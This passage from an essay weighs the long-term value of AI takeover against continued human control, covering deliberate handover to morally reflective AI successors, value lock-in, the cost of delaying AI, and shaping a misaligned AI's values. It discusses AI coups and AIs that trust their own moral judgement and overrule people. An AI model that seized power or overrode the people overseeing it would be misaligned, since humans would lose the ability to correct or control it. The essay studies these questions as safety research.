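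However, some people could give their resources to a better successor even if most don't. If people who own 20% of the galaxies give their share to an AI that would use it at a density of 0.8, and everyone else stays at 0.1, *H* is 0.24, which is higher than an *A* of 0.2. This assumes that property rights survive and that the majority doesn't forbid such transfers.

People also have more reason to fear a change that is harder to reverse. Barnett asked Shah about a conscious alien species, no smarter than humans, that immigrated to Earth through a portal. Shah found this more worrying than unaligned AI of human ability, because people would have less control over the aliens, but less worrying than unaligned AI in general, which might be superintelligent. He added that he had barely thought about the question.

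### Choosing a successor on purpose

If people could design a successor whose future would be worth 0.8, rather than hand over to the AI they happen to have built, the gain from handing over would be 0.7. Human control would then be worth more than an *A* of 0.2 whenever *p* was above about 14%. Greenblatt reasons this way when he says that, if he shared Barnett's factual views, he would favour a voluntary handover to a carefully constructed successor, because on those views both futures leave massive amounts of value unused.

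This argument is a good reply to people who welcome a takeover because they are disappointed in humanity. If people would waste most of the universe, an AI with more or less accidental values probably would too, while a successor designed by people might not. But people who would waste the universe might also never agree to hand control to such a successor.

In another exchange with Barnett, Greenblatt described the process he would prefer. People would first think about which beings to trust, for as long as more thinking seemed useful. They would then hand over to slightly smarter beings, who would also think for a long time before handing over to others, and so on. He would be fairly happy with slow genetic engineering as the method, but would prefer something even slower and more deliberate. Errors could accumulate over a long chain of handovers. If each had a 99% chance of preserving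 what mattered, the chance of preserving it through a hundred would be about 37%.

*We Should Hand Off To Morally Reflective AIs* (2026) makes a longer case for deliberate handover. Bentham's Bulldog, a pseudonymous blogger, wrote the essay as a visiting scholar at Forethought. It recommends eventually leaving most high-stakes decisions to AIs that take moral arguments seriously and sometimes change their aims in response. The essay argues that such AIs could be kinder and far more intelligent than people, and fast enough to keep up with rapidly changing technology.

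The essay compares three kinds of future. In the best, AIs discover the correct moral view and follow it. In the second, there is no correct view, and AIs find a compromise between reasonable views, like a parliament whose seats reflect what people would believe after ideal reflection. In the third, which Bentham's Bulldog expects without a handover, nobody systematically aims at what is best. Bentham's Bulldog guesses that a compromise is worth less than a tenth of the best future, and an unguided future less than a tenth of a compromise. An unguided future would then be worth less than 1% of the best one, so a handover with a 5% chance of leading to the best future would be worth at least five times as much, even if it otherwise led to nothing of value.

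Bentham's Bulldog opposes a careless gamble, though a calculation like that could justify one. According to the essay, people should hand over control only after getting strong evidence that the AIs aren't scheming, are good at philosophy, and have preferences that are stable but open to argument. The AIs should also have made good decisions in less important matters first, such as running a company. The essay says that giving control to a misaligned AI would be extremely bad, but that within 500 years people will surely either know whether they have solved alignment or be dead.

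A utilitarian would lose very little by being this cautious. Greenblatt estimates that each year of delay loses about one part in 10 billion of the accessible resources, so 500 years of testing would lose about one part in 20 million. Almost any improvement in the choice of successor would outweigh that loss, provided people kept the choice open in the meantime.

It is harder to explain why people would ever agree to hand over power. Bentham's Bulldog argues that people left in charge would ignore good moral advice. If an AI told them that the best outcome was an enormous population with lives barely worth living, they probably wouldn't create it. But people who rejected that advice would have the same reason not to give the AI power. The essay's reply is that people already leave the future to later generations whose values they don't fully share, and that AIs' superior abilities would create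 strong incentives to rely on them, as a chief executive might pick a more capable successor. The handover could also happen gradually, if governments gave digital minds political rights and those minds came to outnumber humans.

However, those incentives reward competence, and a highly competent AI might not care about ethics. Bentham's Bulldog also worries about AIs that only maximise profit, and hopes that companies and governments will train AIs to be virtuous before the shift happens. People might be more willing to accept the shift under a compromise like the one Moorhouse and MacAskill imagine between humans. Humans would keep the solar system and a large share of other resources, and AIs would decide how to use the rest.

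### How long the choice stays open

Humans could also destroy option value by making a choice permanent. Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman argue that advanced AI would make it possible, for the first time in history, to build institutions that pursue a chosen goal for millions or even trillions of years. A significant fraction of the world's powers could do this by setting up such an institution and equipping it to defend itself. MacAskill argued in his 2025 work for Forethought that decisions made this century could have permanent effects for similar reasons.

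If a government used such an institution to impose present-day values on every galaxy, *p* would be zero from then on, and human control would have no more option value than AI control. The same technology could also protect the option, for instance by enforcing a ban on settling distant galaxies until people have thought for longer. The ban would also be a lasting commitment, but much less restrictive.

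Without such a commitment, values will change. Bentham's Bulldog thinks the values that spread most efficiently are the most likely to survive over very long periods, and that these could be far from both current human values and the correct moral view. People who want to keep control forever would therefore have to fix their values in place or let competition change them. Staying in control is useful mainly as a temporary arrangement while people find something better.

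### What follows for delaying AI

In *Astronomical Waste*, Bostrom calculated that a utilitarian should accept delaying space settlement by over 10 million years to reduce existential risk by one percentage point. Galaxies last for billions of years, so settling them somewhat later wastes only a small fraction of them, whereas a catastrophe wastes everything. Many people have used this reasoning to support slowing down AI.

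For AI takeover, the calculation has to include *r*, because reducing the chance of takeover by one percentage point gains 0.01 × (1 − *r*)*H*. With Greenblatt's figure of one part in 10 billion a year, the longest delay worth accepting for that gain is as follows.

| *r* | Longest worthwhile delay |
|---|---|
| 0 | 100 million years |
| 0.5 | 50 million years |
| 0.99 | 1 million years |
| 1 | none |

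Barnett's essay on delaying AI concerns the last row. He says that people who invoke astronomical waste usually assume, and seldom argue, that a takeover would destroy nearly all future value. He thinks that without that assumption or an attachment to the human species, the main question is whether delay is good for people alive now.

He tried to answer this with a rough calculation. About 68 million people would die in each year of a ten-year pause. If AI could have saved them all, the pause would lead to 680 million deaths, or about 8.3% of the world's population. If it lowered the risk of an AI catastrophe from 2% to 1%, it would lead to far more deaths than it prevented. To break even, a pause would have to reduce the risk by roughly 0.8 percentage points a year. The assumption that AI would immediately prevent every death is very generous and makes the death toll from waiting look as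 large as possible.

The critic whose 2% figure Barnett had used replied that he had meant it as a lower bound. He expected a pause to reduce the risk by notably more than one percentage point a year, though he thought a true pause was nearly impossible. He also objected that Barnett couldn't call his opponents speciesist and leave them to prove that an AI civilisation would be worth less. Barnett answered that the ignorance was symmetrical, since an AI civilisation could be far better or far worse than a human one, and that the right response was to suspend judgement.

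But suspending judgement is a reason to wait if waiting might bring an answer. In the earlier example, the AI's future was equally likely to be worth 0.4 or nothing, and that uncertainty made the option valuable. Barnett could reply that people wouldn't act on what they learned, so the value of waiting again depends on *p*.

Another commenter gave reasons that don't depend on counting welfare. He said people have inherited obligations from the past, owe something to the next few generations, and have no right to trade away those generations' influence to AI systems. Barnett would accept that someone can hold this view, since he claims only that it isn't utilitarian.

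Greenblatt thinks a year's delay matters to the long-term future almost entirely through its indirect effects, such as whether safety research and government policy improve in the meantime, and that these favour some delay at present. He suggested waiting until another year of delay reduces the risk by no more than other dangers, such as nuclear war, increase it. He put this point at a reduction of between 0.01% and 0.1% a year for someone focused on the long term, and about 1% for someone who cares only about people already alive. If *r* were one half, preventing a takeover would be worth half as much, and the long-term figures would double but stay well below 1%.

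Barnett once listed how much he would value four outcomes, without limiting himself to utilitarian considerations, though he said he hadn't thought much about the exact numbers. He put aligned AI at 100% if built tomorrow and 50% if built in a hundred years, and unaligned AI at 15% if built tomorrow and 25% if built in a hundred years. He values aligned AI less if it comes later because he cares about the people, relationships and values that exist now, most of which will be gone by then. On these numbers, a hundred-year delay that guaranteed alignment would be worthwhile only if the chance of alignment without the delay were below about 41%.

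### Shaping the AI's values in case control fails

People who fail to prevent a takeover may still have influenced what the AI wants. Greenblatt ranks this below keeping control, but in another exchange he said he might come to think that giving AIs more sensible values is a better use of effort than preventing takeover. He had spent about one working day comparing the two futures, and guessed that the people whose judgement he would trust had together spent less than three years of full-time work on the question.

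The two kinds of work can be compared given *r* and the chance of takeover. Greenblatt guessed in that exchange that the chance of an AI coup was about 25%. At that chance, if better training could raise *A* from 25% to 35% of *H*, it would increase expected value by 0.25 × 0.1, or 2.5% of *H*. Work to prevent takeover would have to lower the chance by about 3.3 percentage points to gain as much.

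Finnveden has proposed research into this kind of fallback, including which traits we would most want a misaligned AI to have. For a utilitarian, an obvious candidate is a desire to create as much welfare as possible, but an AI that always wants more of something has more to gain from seizing power. Suppose that training an AI to have this desire raised the value of a future under its control from 0.1 to 0.5 of *H*, but also raised the chance of takeover from 10% to 20%. The expected loss would rise from 9% to 10% of *H*, so the training would do slightly more harm than good.

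The traits that Bentham's Bulldog wants in a successor raise a similar difficulty. The essay favours training AIs to be virtuous and to seek the correct moral view, over training them just to follow rules. If such an AI took over, it might listen to arguments for creating happy minds, which would preserve some of the option value. But an AI that trusted its own moral judgement might also be more willing to overrule people. Developers could try to teach it both to revise its values and to leave power with humans, but a takeover would mean that they had failed at the second, and perhaps at the first as well.

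Other traits might be safer to aim for. Greenblatt suggests that conflict avoidance or better decision theory could matter more for the long-term future than preventing takeover or changing an AI's values. An AI that dealt sensibly with threats would be less likely to waste resources on fighting or to cause suffering through extortion, whatever its other goals. Teaching this wouldn't require settling what welfare is, and it would also be useful in an AI that people controlled.

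Greenblatt has also considered how to keep a takeover from killing huge numbers of people. An AI that gave even a little weight to the wishes of living humans might negotiate instead of fighting, especially if people had made credible offers in advance. He thinks reducing the violence would matter enormously to people alive today but might do little for the long-term future. He says contracts with AIs could matter for both if an AI would accept a modest share of resources instead of everything. The AI would then have a reason to leave humans in charge of the rest and able to choose a successor.
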